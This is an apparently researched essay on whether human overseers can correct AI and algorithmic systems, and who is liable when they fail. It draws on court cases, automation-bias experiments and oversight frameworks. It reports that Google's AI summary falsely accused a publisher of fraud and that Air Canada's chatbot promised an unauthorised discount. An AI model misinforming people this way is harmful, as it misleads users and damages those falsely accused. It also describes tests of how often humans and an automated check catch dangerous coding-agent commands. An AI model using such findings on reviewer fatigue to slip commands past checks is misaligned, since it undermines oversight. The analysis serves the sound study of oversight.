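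Htin relies on the Learned Hand formula, a test for negligence named after an American judge. Someone is negligent under the formula if the burden of taking a precaution was less than the probability of the harm multiplied by the size of the loss. For the doctor, the burden of checking is practically infinite. But the formula then implies that she was not negligent, and Htin acknowledges that some people would argue this. Failing an impossible duty is automatically negligent only if the court ignores the impossibility, as it might if it knows with hindsight that the tool was wrong.

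The formula is more useful once one asks whose precautions to count. Suppose a careful check would cost the benefits agency an extra €20 in staff time per flag and catch half of the wrong ones. Since one flag in ten is wrong, one careful check in twenty would prevent a wrongful stop, at a cost of €400 each. If a wrongful stop costs a claimant more than €400 on average, the agency is negligent not to pay for the checks. The caseworker cannot buy herself that time, so the same calculation does not make her negligent. (European courts do not generally apply the formula itself, though they often weigh similar factors.)

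Htin's proposals would shift responsibility in the same direction. Deployers would have to design the work around human abilities and train overseers to deal with failures. Developers would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless they showed that they had followed a recognised standard. If an overseer's task was impossible, that is therefore a reason to hold the organisation that assigned it responsible, although a manager or a court may disagree.

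### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A Florida jury had to divide fault between a person supervising a system and the company that made it. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system he was supposed to supervise. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

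Tesla blamed McGee alone. His foot had been on the accelerator, which overrode the automatic speed control, and he had taken his eyes off the road. The plaintiffs accepted that he was at fault but argued that Tesla had let drivers use Autopilot on roads it was not designed for, and had encouraged them to trust it too much. McGee testified that he had expected the car to brake if something was in front of it.

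In August 2025 the jury assigned 67 per cent of the fault to McGee and 33 per cent to Tesla. It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owed about $43 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. In February 2026 the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

The jury assigned part of the blame to Tesla, but it did not excuse the driver, McGee, on the grounds that people are bad at supervising automation. McGee had more control than a typical liability sponge, since he could have looked up and braked. Juries do not give reasons, so nobody can tell how much of Tesla's share was due to Autopilot's design and how much to its warnings. Because of the punitive damages, Tesla had to pay far more than its share of the fault would suggest.

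The share still mattered. Tesla did not owe the $86 million or so in compensation that corresponded to McGee's fault. Under the EU's new product liability rules, a manufacturer of a defective car would owe the victims full compensation and would have to pursue the driver for his part. The victims would no longer bear the risk that he could not pay. (The directive does not provide for punitive damages, and European courts usually award much less for injuries.)

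Benavides is weaker evidence about people who oversee systems as part of their job, because McGee was driving his own car and no employer had set his hours or told him how closely to watch the system.

### Google's AI summaries and the user who could have checked

The Munich ruling concerned ordinary search engine users, who had even less responsibility for the system. When someone typed a publisher's name into Google, the search box suggested adding the German word for "scam". Google's AI summary then answered "Yes" and accused the publisher of luring customers into subscription traps. It had confused the publisher with unrelated companies, and one source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publisher.

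Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI-generated information blindly. In its judgment of 28 May 2026, LG München I accepted that users might be able to check the summary, but held that whoever makes a statement is not normally released from liability because it can be disproved by further research. The summary was complete in itself and did not warn that it might be unreliable, so users had little reason to look further. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if people had to check every link themselves.

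The court attributed the summary to Google because only Google could influence the AI and its algorithms. Google could also have compared the summary with the pages it drew on, but had not done so even after the publisher complained. The court also worried about a gap in protection. If Google was not answerable, the publisher might have no one to sue, because the linked websites had never made the accusation. The Court of Justice had used similar reasoning about SCHUFA's credit scores.

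This ruling is good evidence that a company can't use human oversight as a defence by pointing to a person who could have caught the error. But a search user is not an overseer in the AI Act's sense, because nobody has trained or assigned her to check the system. The court also awarded no damages and granted only an interim injunction, a provisional order to stop repeating the claims. This kind of order does not require fault.

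Other German courts may disagree with the Munich judgment. Four days after it, a Berlin court declined to treat AI summaries as Google's own commercial communication, since users understand that they draw on other websites (Grünecker, *AI Search Engines Before German Courts*, 2026). The Berlin case was about trademarks and unfair competition, not false accusations, so both rulings could stand. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) cites rulings from Frankfurt, Hamburg and Hamm to argue that the courts are converging on the Munich view, but the Berlin ruling shows that this overstates their agreement. The Hamm case can go to the Federal Court of Justice.

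*AI and Liability* (Schneier, 2026) supports the Munich approach with the argument that if human writers had produced the summaries, their employer would have been liable for the inaccuracies. Schneier also cites Air Canada, whose chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to honour. The airline lost the case after arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

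An employer who pays for an employee's mistake can sometimes recover money from her and can always threaten her job, but it can do neither to a chatbot. Appointing an overseer therefore gives an organisation someone to blame internally, even though the organisation remains liable to outsiders. According to Darapaneni and colleagues, no court has yet divided responsibility between an organisation that uses an AI agent and the person who reviews the agent's work.

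## Can overseers correct what a system does?

Overseers can correct some of a system's errors, but in most experiments they miss many, and they sometimes overturn correct outputs. Human checks help most when the software is poor and the mistake is visible in the individual case, and least when the software is nearly always right, because people then have little reason to keep checking.

### A survey of 41 oversight policies

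Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 laws, guidance documents, court rulings and manuals that set out how people should oversee algorithms in government. He found three approaches:

- Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. Many of these follow Article 22 of the GDPR.
- Fourteen emphasise human discretion. Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, for example, uses software to score reports of child neglect, but stresses that supervisors have "full discretion" over which reports to pursue.
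- Seven call for "meaningful" human input. Broadly, the reviewer must be able to disagree with the algorithm, understand how it works and weigh other information too.

The numbers do not measure how common each approach is worldwide, because Green found the 41 documents by searching, and ten of them concern US risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare.

He found two flaws. One is that very little evidence supports the assumption that people can do this job. A nominal reviewer is enough to escape a rule against "solely" automated decisions, and real discretion often goes wrong too. Police in London judged the matches from a facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they really were. US judges do depart from risk scores, but often to detain people whom the software would have released, and they tend to be harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with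 the same score. (A judge may know something that the score leaves out, so not every departure of this kind is a mistake.)

Green argues that "meaningful" oversight does little better. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. He thinks the job itself is part of the problem, because agencies buy algorithms that predict better than their staff and then ask the same staff to check the predictions.

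The other flaw is that oversight makes bad tools look acceptable and shifts the blame for them to front-line staff. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court had doubts about COMPAS, a score that predicts whether a defendant will be arrested again, but it let judges use the score in sentencing provided they kept their discretion. In Detroit, police arrested a man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The police chief, who had admitted that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time, said "it wasn't facial recognition that failed" and blamed the investigation. The department disciplined the detective and the commanding officer.

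Green accepts that the detective should have investigated properly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose the tool. His examples show that officials use human oversight to defend doubtful software, but not that they would have given up the software without human overseers, so nobody knows how large this effect is.

### Why catching most errors can achieve little

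Overseers can overturn right outputs as well as miss wrong ones. Suppose the benefits agency's caseworkers catch 60 of the 100 wrong fraud flags each week but also overturn 5 per cent of the 900 right ones. Forty wrong flags remain and 45 correctly flagged frauds continue, so total errors fall only from 100 to 85.

The total counts both kinds of error equally. Sixty innocent people and 45 dishonest ones keep their payments. Many would consider that a good trade-off, since someone whose payment is wrongly stopped can lose her home. An agency that looked only at overall accuracy would see a small improvement for a lot of staff time.

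The benefit also depends on the software's quality. The table shows what the same caseworkers would do with 1,000 flags from better and worse programs.

| Share of flags that are right | Errors without review | Wrong flags missed | Right flags overturned | Errors after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 850 | 340 | 8 | 348 |
| 50% | 500 | 200 | 25 | 225 |
| 90% | 100 | 40 | 45 | 85 |
| 99% | 10 | 4 | 50 | 54 |

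When more than about 92 per cent of the flags are right, these caseworkers add more errors than they remove. Real caseworkers would probably overturn fewer flags if they knew how rarely the software was wrong, but they would probably also catch fewer wrong flags.

Older research found a similar pattern. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) summarises a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people and AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. Combining them reduced accuracy where the AI was better than the people and improved it where the AI was not. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes an example, a 2024 trial of 50 doctors. Doctors who could consult a language model scored 76 per cent on diagnostic reasoning and those without one scored 74, while the model alone scored 16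 points more than the doctors without it.

However, outperforming both the person alone and the machine alone is a very high standard. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, call this synergy and treat it as the most demanding of three ways oversight can be effective. An overseer can also reduce harm by taking over when the system fails or by detecting its errors. Caseworkers who save 60 innocent claimants have reduced one serious harm, even if the software alone would have scored better overall.

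### Recruiters and lenders advised by a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory system. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. In summer 2023, each chose between two applicants twelve times. The applicants were real people who had earlier added up numbers against the clock and decided how much of a loan to pay back. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done well.

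One group made decisions without AI. Another received recommendations from a "fair" AI, which ignored gender and nationality. A third received recommendations from a "generic" AI, which used both. It favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told this third group that relying on the AI might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Without AI, they had tended to prefer women. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to discriminate against Italians.

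Yet they did not follow either AI closely. Even when the AI graded one applicant well above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55 per cent of the time, little better than chance. Most of them would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues concluded that the professionals showed more algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take an algorithm's advice, than automation bias. Overseers can therefore reject much of a system's advice and still be influenced by the prejudice in it. A high override rate is evidence of correction only if overseers override the system in the right cases.

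The professionals were unlikely to spot individual errors, because nobody can tell from a stranger's age and income how fast that person can add. The experiment is better evidence about whether people resist biased advice than about whether a caseworker can find a mistake in a file.

Participants in a University of Washington experiment deferred to the AI much more. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that 528 people in the United States screened applicants for 16 jobs with simulated AI recommendations. They mirrored the AI's racial preferences even when those were moderate. Norton (2026) puts the rate of following biased advice at 90% in *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says*.

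The applicants in the Washington experiment were equally qualified, so no single recommendation was visibly wrong. The bias appeared only across many decisions, and someone checking one shortlist at a time would not see it. Many errors that come from a wrong goal would be just as hard to spot.

### Doctors given a wrong diagnosis

Medical cases make a better test of error detection because they usually have a right answer. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. According to NEJM Clinician,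 about 70 per cent of the participants consulted ChatGPT.

Doctors given sound AI advice listed the correct diagnosis first in 90.5 per cent of cases, compared with 76.1 per cent for doctors whose AI advice contained planted errors. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 18 percentage points. The researchers concluded that even trained doctors defer to flawed AI.

But the same figures show a good deal of correction. The second group scored 76.1 per cent overall, so even if they got every sound case right, they must have got at least about 52 per cent of the flawed cases right. If the planted errors concerned the main diagnosis, a doctor who copied ChatGPT would have got none of the flawed cases right.

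The trial also had no group without AI, so part of the gap may only reflect how much correct advice helps. A simulated study of 223 health professionals, which *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites, did measure a baseline, and found that correct advice helped greatly while incorrect advice lowered accuracy well below it. This is stronger evidence that incorrect advice itself reduces accuracy.

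An earlier experiment, from 2023, produced a more dramatic result. Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate, with suggestions from what the radiologists believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that a wrong suggestion cut the accuracy of inexperienced readers from about 80 to 20 per cent. Very experienced readers fell from 82 to 46 per cent, so expertise reduced the effect but fell well short of preventing it.

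The knee-scan trial that Bauer cites, also from 2023, is harder to interpret. In it, 45.5 per cent of the clinicians' errors were attributed to automation bias, but this figure doesn't show how often they made errors. If the AI prevented most of their other mistakes, the share could be high even if they made few errors in total.

### Users who approve a coding agent's commands

Coding agents write software and run commands on a user's computer, and many ask for permission first. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 97 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). That figure alone is weak evidence about whether users can correct the agent, because most requests are harmless.

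Anthropic therefore ran a more direct test, with 1,053 paid testers hired through a research firm. Partway through each tester's session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage. The testers refused the command in 143 cases, or 13.6 per cent. An automated check that reviews each command before it runs blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 per cent. The testers caught about 17 per cent of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

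The testers refused only six of the 116 commands that the automated check let through, so using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for the automated check alone.

Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no code of their own to lose, and developers might be more careful with real projects, particularly if they were held responsible for any damage. The test also covered only dangerous commands, so a check that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. A full comparison would also count the harmless commands each side stopped.

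In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans, instead of asking the user each time. The company still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

### Michigan's fraud findings, recounted

Michigan's unemployment agency made real decisions on a large scale. Its error rate was 93 per cent without human review and 44 per cent with it, which looks like strong evidence that overseers reduce errors.

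The Associated Press (2017) reported in January 2017 that the 93 per cent figure came from a first batch of about 22,000 cases that the computer had decided alone. By August the agency had reviewed 62,784 cases from 2013 to 2015 in which it had imposed a penalty and nobody had appealed. The computer alone had decided 40,195 of them, and the agency reversed 85 per cent of those, according to MIRS News Service (2017). WKAR's *Michigan Reverses 70 Percent of Fraud Cases, To Refund $21M* (2017) puts the total number of reversals at about 44,000, which leaves roughly 9,800 among the 22,589 cases with staff involvement. A fairer comparison is therefore between the 85 per cent reversed when the computer decided alone and the 44 per cent reversed when staff were involved.

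It is still unlikely that the staff halved the error rate. The percentages cover only findings that the agency issued, so they exclude any wrong flags that staff dismissed. If 85 per cent of the flags that reached the staff were also wrong, the staff would have had to dismiss nearly nine in ten of the wrong flags, while keeping almost all the right ones, to bring the figure down to 44 per cent. Hardly any group of overseers in the experiments came close. The cases that staff handled probably differed from the automated ones from the start.

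The reasons for the reversals support the same conclusion. In May 2017, about halfway through its review of the cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency published a breakdown in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72 per cent of the reversals, the agency had averaged the claimant's wages over a whole quarter. For example, if a woman earned $6,500 in the first six weeks of a quarter, then lost her job and claimed benefits, averaging would give her wages of $500 a week for all 13 weeks, so she would appear to have worked while claiming.

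Averaging was the agency's own practice. An employee who checked the case carefully but applied the same practice would have confirmed the finding. The correction came from outside, when the US Department of Labor disallowed the method. (Not everyone whose case the agency reversed was necessarily innocent. It dropped these findings unless the employer supplied weekly wage records, and employers often did not.)

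Another 15 per cent of the reversals happened because the agency reached the claimant and obtained new information. An overseer with enough time could have done that before anyone lost money. The state later banned fraud findings without human verification. That law might prevent errors of this kind, but it would not have stopped staff from averaging wages.

### Designs that help people notice errors

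Overseers do better when they have something to compare with the system's answer. Green cites an evaluation in Allegheny County in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. One likely reason is that they knew both the algorithm's score and what the caller had reported. He also cites experiments in which people made better use of an algorithm if they had to make a preliminary decision before seeing its suggestion.

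The benefits agency could ask caseworkers to record their view of each file before seeing its fraud score. It would also have to include some claimants whom the software had not flagged, because caseworkers currently receive only flagged files and so already know the software's result. The agency would have to pay for the extra time this takes.

Asking people fewer and larger questions may also help. Claude Code's users reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents, compared with 3 per cent of its individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably reflect taste, but users are clearly reading the plans. The fall from 17 to 5 per cent in Anthropic's test is a reason to keep review sessions short.

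Better software can make overseers less attentive. *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, an older study of recruitment by Dell'Acqua, found that people were tempted to stop making an effort when the AI was high-quality, so they could get better results with a less accurate one. Few agencies would choose worse software, but they could borrow Anthropic's method and add test files to the weekly list, with some flags known to be wrong and others known to be right. This might keep caseworkers alert, and it would measure how many wrong flags they catch and how many right ones they overturn. Inspectors who now see only appointment and training records would then have evidence of whether oversight works.

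### Institutional oversight

Green proposes moving the main safeguard from the individual overseer to the institution that wants to use the algorithm. He calls this institutional oversight, and it has two stages.

First, the agency would have to justify in writing why it should use the algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by police. For the rest, the agency would have to show that the algorithm is accurate and fair, and that the decision does not depend too heavily on individual judgement. If it planned to rely on overseers, it would have to provide evidence that they can do the job, ideally from experiments with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the system. Monitoring would continue once the system was in use. None of the policies in Green's survey required such tests of overseers before a system went into use.

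In the second stage, the agency publishes its justification, and the public or an elected body must approve it before the agency can use the algorithm. Green's model for local government is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

This remedy suits the Michigan case well. A reviewer who saw one file at a time had little chance of challenging the wage averaging, but someone who examined the whole method before it was introduced might have asked about the averaging. The remedy would also make it harder for agency leaders to blame a caseworker, because the leaders would have signed the document that said caseworkers could do the job.

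The Joint Research Centre reached a similar conclusion from its own experiment. The full report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), recommends moving from individual oversight to an integrated system. It calls for guidelines on when to override the AI, regular checks on the results of AI-assisted decisions, and data for decision-makers on their own performance and biases. The professionals interviewed for the report had also asked for clearer guidance. They said they would put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness if the two conflicted, so overseers who think like them are unlikely to correct a bias that benefits the company.

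One objection to Green is that he defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgement at the moment an algorithm produces a result. Gaube and colleagues use the term for at least three layers: someone corrects individual outputs in real time, developers or managers look for patterns across many cases and change the system, and compliance staff enforce the rules. On this wider definition, most of Green's evidence counts against relying on the first layer alone, and the institutional oversight he proposes would strengthen the others. Article 26(5) of the AI Act already goes beyond individual outputs, since it can require the benefits agency to suspend the software.

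Green would also presume that oversight is ineffective unless an agency proves otherwise. That presumption is sensible for new purchases but works poorly for software already in use. When 85 per cent of the findings are wrong, even a mediocre reviewer prevents a great deal of harm, and an agency should be able to appoint one without waiting for an experiment. Green does not want algorithms to run without overseers, so this objection is more about the order of reforms than their aim.

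Institutional oversight is itself largely untested. Green demands evidence that caseworkers can recognise when software wrongly flags a case, but he offers no comparable evidence that a city council can recognise a weak justification for using the software. The agency writes that justification and has an incentive to make the software look good. A council that approved it without understanding the tests would give the public the same false sense of security that Green criticises, and would add the authority of elected politicians to it.

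## Does making overseers answerable make them better at correcting errors?

Overseers tend to check a system more carefully when they expect to have to justify the accuracy of their decisions. If they expect to justify only their disagreements with the system, they have a reason to stop disagreeing. Assigning responsibility to overseers can therefore help them correct errors in some workplaces and discourage them from doing so in others.

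### Experiments with students and pilots

In *Automation*, a report to NASA, the psychologist Linda Skitka describes a study of automation bias in which 80 students flew eight simulated flights on a simple flight simulator. They kept a target centred with a joystick while watching gauges and a map. Half also had an automated aid that signalled when to press a button. The researchers warned these students that the aid could be wrong, and told them that the gauges and map were always right.

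The aid failed to report six events that the students should have reacted to. Students with the aid missed 2.4 of these on average, while those without it missed 0.2. On six other occasions, the aid gave an instruction that the gauges or the map contradicted. The students followed it about four times, and almost a quarter of them followed it all six times. They did so even though they underestimated the aid's reliability, which they put at just over 80 per cent when it was 94 per cent.

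*Accountability and Automation Bias*, by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000), used this kind of simulation to test whether accountability helps. Participants who expected to justify their overall performance, or the accuracy of their decisions, made fewer errors of both kinds. Accountability for other parts of the job, such as the joystick task, did not have the same effect. The benefits agency could easily hold caseworkers accountable for the wrong thing, such as the number of files they clear, which would give them no reason to look for wrong flags.

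Two years earlier, *Automation Bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, had reported a less encouraging result for professional pilots. The pilots flew simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed, and the researchers told some of them that they would have to account for their performance. This made no significant difference. However, pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation. The feeling may have made them careful, or careful pilots may also feel more accountable. Pilots already answer for their aircraft at work, so an interview with a researcher may have added little to their sense of accountability.

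There is little other evidence. Wilkins (2019), in *Can Accountability be Instilled, in the Absence of an Authority Figure*, found only two earlier studies of accountability in people who work with automation, the one from 2000 and *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, in which 52 students did a simulated combat task with an unreliable aid. Wilkins counts both as evidence that accountability reduces errors. Wilkins then had 40 people play a computer game with an automated partner. Half expected an interview afterwards, and half believed that nobody was collecting data. The two groups played differently, but they did not differ significantly in how ready they felt to justify their decisions. Wilkins also points out that nobody knows how long such effects last. Overseers who check carefully because they expect an interview may not keep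 doing so over years in the job.

### Who the overseer answers to

Accountability can reduce a bias, leave it unchanged or make it worse, according to a review by Lerner (2003). An earlier review, which Wilkins summarises, found that accountability helps most when people learn about it before they decide and do not know their audience. If they know what the audience wants to hear, they can prepare that answer instead of thinking about the case. In *Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions*, Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla apply this to company managers, who may expect that the outsiders they report to will value an algorithm's advice.

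A caseworker knows which answer will please a manager who has promised savings to the government. She would find it harder to guess what an independent appeals tribunal wants, so she might prepare for it by reading the file.

Public scandal may have a similar effect. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021) found that Dutch citizens acting as decision-makers followed advice more readily when it matched stereotypes about a group, whether it came from an algorithm or a human expert. They repeated the experiment with 1,345 civil servants shortly after a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm. The civil servants did not show this pattern, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal had made them more alert to discrimination. This is only tentative evidence, since civil servants may differ from other citizens anyway and nobody asked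 them to justify their answers.

### When agreeing is the safer choice

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) describes how accountability can make overseers less likely to correct errors. An overseer who has to file a report whenever she overrides the system may let a bad output stand if she doubts that she could explain her reasons well.

Suppose a caseworker has read a file and thinks the fraud flag is 70 per cent likely to be wrong. The agency's auditors catch half of the frauds that caseworkers let go, but only one in ten claimants whose payments are wrongly stopped appeals. The caseworker is reprimanded if either kind of mistake is discovered. If she dismisses the flag, her risk of a reprimand is 15 per cent (half of 30). If she confirms it, the risk is 7 per cent (a tenth of 70). Confirming the flag is therefore safer for her unless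 she is more than 83 per cent sure that it is wrong. If both kinds of mistake were equally likely to be discovered, she would be safer dismissing any flag that was more likely wrong than right.

Fear of blame seems to have influenced judges' bail decisions in Kentucky. *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2024) compared decisions made with and without an algorithm's recommendation. In marginal cases, a lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 40 per cent. Albright argues that decisions should not have changed if judges had used the recommendations only to predict who would misbehave. The results are consistent with recommendations giving judges "reputational cover" if someone they release is arrested again for violence. This cover may have improved some decisions, if fear of blame had been keeping low-risk defendants in jail.

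Following an algorithm's advice may not protect judges from public blame, though. Ozer, Waggoner and Kennedy (2024), in *The Paradox of Algorithms and Blame on Public Decision-makers*, asked Americans about an invented judge who gave a repeat drunk driver probation. The driver then killed a pedestrian. In some versions an algorithm had recommended probation, and in others it had recommended prison and the judge had overruled it. In the first study, with about 2,800 respondents, the judge who followed the algorithm and the judge who overruled it both received slightly more blame than one who had decided without advice, by 9 and 6 per cent of the scale. The difference between the first two was not significant, and in a second study their differences from the unaided judge disappeared. Some respondents blamed a judge who agreed with the algorithm more because they thought he had given up his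 duty to use his own judgement.

*The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* measures what judges do, while Ozer and colleagues measured what members of the public think, so both findings could be right. Judges might expect an algorithm's recommendation to reduce the blame they get from voters when it would not, or they might worry more about newspapers and political opponents. The kind of harm may also matter. *The algorithm let them do it, the algorithm helped them do it* used scenarios from courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare in which the decision appeared biased. In these scenarios, participants assigned less responsibility to a human who had received AI advice, and advice from another person reduced it by about as much.

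Doctors have a clearer reason to agree with AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which ordinary people acting as jurors decided whether a radiologist was liable for missing an abnormality. The radiologist made the same mistake in every version, but the information about AI varied. AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reports that jurors were more likely to find the radiologist culpable if the AI had detected the abnormality. The effect weakened when jurors learned how often the AI was wrong.

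A radiologist who knew about these results might report everything the AI flags, including false alarms. The experiment did not test this, but Ozer and colleagues mention a school therapist who said he would be unlikely to contradict an AI assessment that a student might be suicidal, because he could be liable. His caution might save a life or put a student through an unnecessary crisis intervention, but in either case he would no longer be checking the AI's assessment.

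The same research team then varied when the radiologist read the scan. Nearly 300 mock jurors heard about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed, according to Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI*. One group heard that the radiologist looked at the scan only after the AI had flagged it, while the other heard that the radiologist interpreted the scan before seeing the AI's result and then looked again. Jurors were significantly more likely to side with the patient when the radiologist had looked only once. Michael Bernstein, one of the researchers, told AJMC (2026), a healthcare journal, that reading twice takes longer but should reduce liability.

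Forming a view first also helped people in the experiments that Green cites, so the procedure that protects the doctor from blame probably also helps her catch errors. The protection may be limited, however. AJMC notes that the researchers do not know whether a second look would reduce liability when the AI misses the problem too.

### What overseers need before accountability can help

Sterz and colleagues start from the idea that oversight exists to reduce risk, and they identify four conditions a person needs in order to do that. The table applies these conditions to a benefits caseworker who has five minutes per flag. The last column gives the researchers' view of what a feeling of accountability can contribute.

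| Condition | Meaning | The caseworker with five minutes | Can accountability help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the outcome | Yes, if her manager lets dismissals stand | No |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the situation and her options | Probably not, if she has no time to check the records | Yes |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out, which includes staying attentive | Doubtful after several hundred flags | Yes |
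| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risks | Depends on what her manager rewards | It can help or harm |

They also define moral responsibility by the first three conditions, so an overseer is effective if and only if she is morally responsible and has fitting intentions. If she lacks any of the first three, she cannot reliably correct the system, and it would be unfair to blame her for failing to. Gaube and colleagues likewise warn about arrangements that give people "the responsibility, but not the agency, to prevent harm".

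The 2019 fire at Notre-Dame in Paris illustrates a lack of epistemic access. Chiodo, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop*, recount that the cathedral's alarm system, which did not use AI, alerted the monitoring office to the fire but did not give its exact location. The employee on duty was working alone on his third day. He sent a guard to look, but the guard climbed to the attic of the wrong building. Nobody called the fire brigade until more than 30 minutes after the alarm. Threatening the employee with dismissal beforehand would not have given him the information he needed to locate the fire.

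The theory also identifies overseers who deserve blame. A caseworker who has the time, records and authority to dismiss a flag, but confirms it because she dislikes the claimant, meets the first three conditions but not the fourth. Accountability is useful here because better software or more time would not change her mind.

A caseworker who has 48 minutes for a file and never opens it is a harder case. She does not know that the flag is wrong. Sterz and colleagues define epistemic access as having sufficient knowledge, so on a literal reading she would not be responsible, which is hard to accept because she chose not to look. The condition works better if it depends on what she could easily have found out. *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* similarly distinguishes "weak" automation bias, where people follow a system without consulting readily accessible evidence against it, from the "strong"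 kind, where they follow it despite knowing of the evidence. The article plausibly links the weak kind to negligence.

Self-control raises a similar problem. According to Sterz and colleagues, oversight fails if the job is so dull that a normal person's mind inevitably wanders. The safety driver in Uber's Tempe crash could blame dullness for a moment's inattention after a long, uneventful drive, but it would be a weaker excuse for looking at a phone, which she could have put away.

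Under these definitions, a fair version of the allocation reading needs most of what the correction reading needs. The two readings conflict when a rule holds an overseer answerable without giving her the means to do the job. The definitions do not show how many real overseers meet the conditions, nor do they settle legal liability. Sterz and colleagues caution against treating them as a blueprint for the law.

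### Tracking and tracing

The philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, judge the whole arrangement of people and machines instead of the overseer alone. They propose two tests for whether it is under meaningful human control:

- Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons, and to the facts that bear on them.
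- Tracing means that an outcome leads back to at least one person who understood what the system could do and understood their own moral responsibility for it.

At the benefits agency, the relevant reason for stopping a payment is that the claimant cheated. One test of tracking is a claimant whose irregular income looks suspicious but has an innocent explanation. If a caseworker reads the explanation and dismisses the flag, the arrangement has responded to the right reason. If she confirms every flag by rote, the result depends on the software alone. Tracking then fails for this claimant if the software misreads irregular income, even though nine in ten flags are correct.

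Tracing requires at least one person who understands both the software's weaknesses and its effects on people, and who accepts responsibility for those effects. The caseworker's name is on the decision, but the outcome does not trace back to her if nobody has explained the software's weaknesses to her. The provider's engineer may know those weaknesses without realising that people lose their homes over a wrong flag. The agency's director may know about the lost homes and accept responsibility for them, but not know how the software works. In that case tracing fails, even though three people were involved. It would succeed if the director had studied the error rates, understood that two caseworkers could not check 1,000 flags a week, and gone ahead.

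It would be proper to blame that director, but 100 innocent people a week could still lose their payments. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require both tracing, which roughly corresponds to the allocation reading, and tracking, which roughly corresponds to the correction reading.

Whether software tracks the relevant human reasons depends on which reasons count as relevant. If the agency's wish to save money counted, software that picked out innocent people who never appeal would track that reason very well. The claimants' interest in keeping money they are entitled to has to count too, and somebody has to decide how much weight to give it.

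### Does closer involvement make responsibility harder to trace?

Chiodo and colleagues argue that there is an unavoidable conflict between giving people more influence over an AI system and being able to say afterwards who caused a failure. They borrow a model from the theory of computation, in which a program can consult an outside source called an "oracle". Here the oracle is a person. They classify set-ups by how often the person's answer can change the program's result, leaving aside the power to stop it, and illustrate each type with a route planner:

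- In trivial monitoring, the driver can only accept the suggested route or ignore it. Her answer never changes the calculation.
- In an endpoint action, the planner offers several routes and the driver picks one. The program asks one question that matters and adopts the answer as its result, which mathematicians call a many-one reduction.
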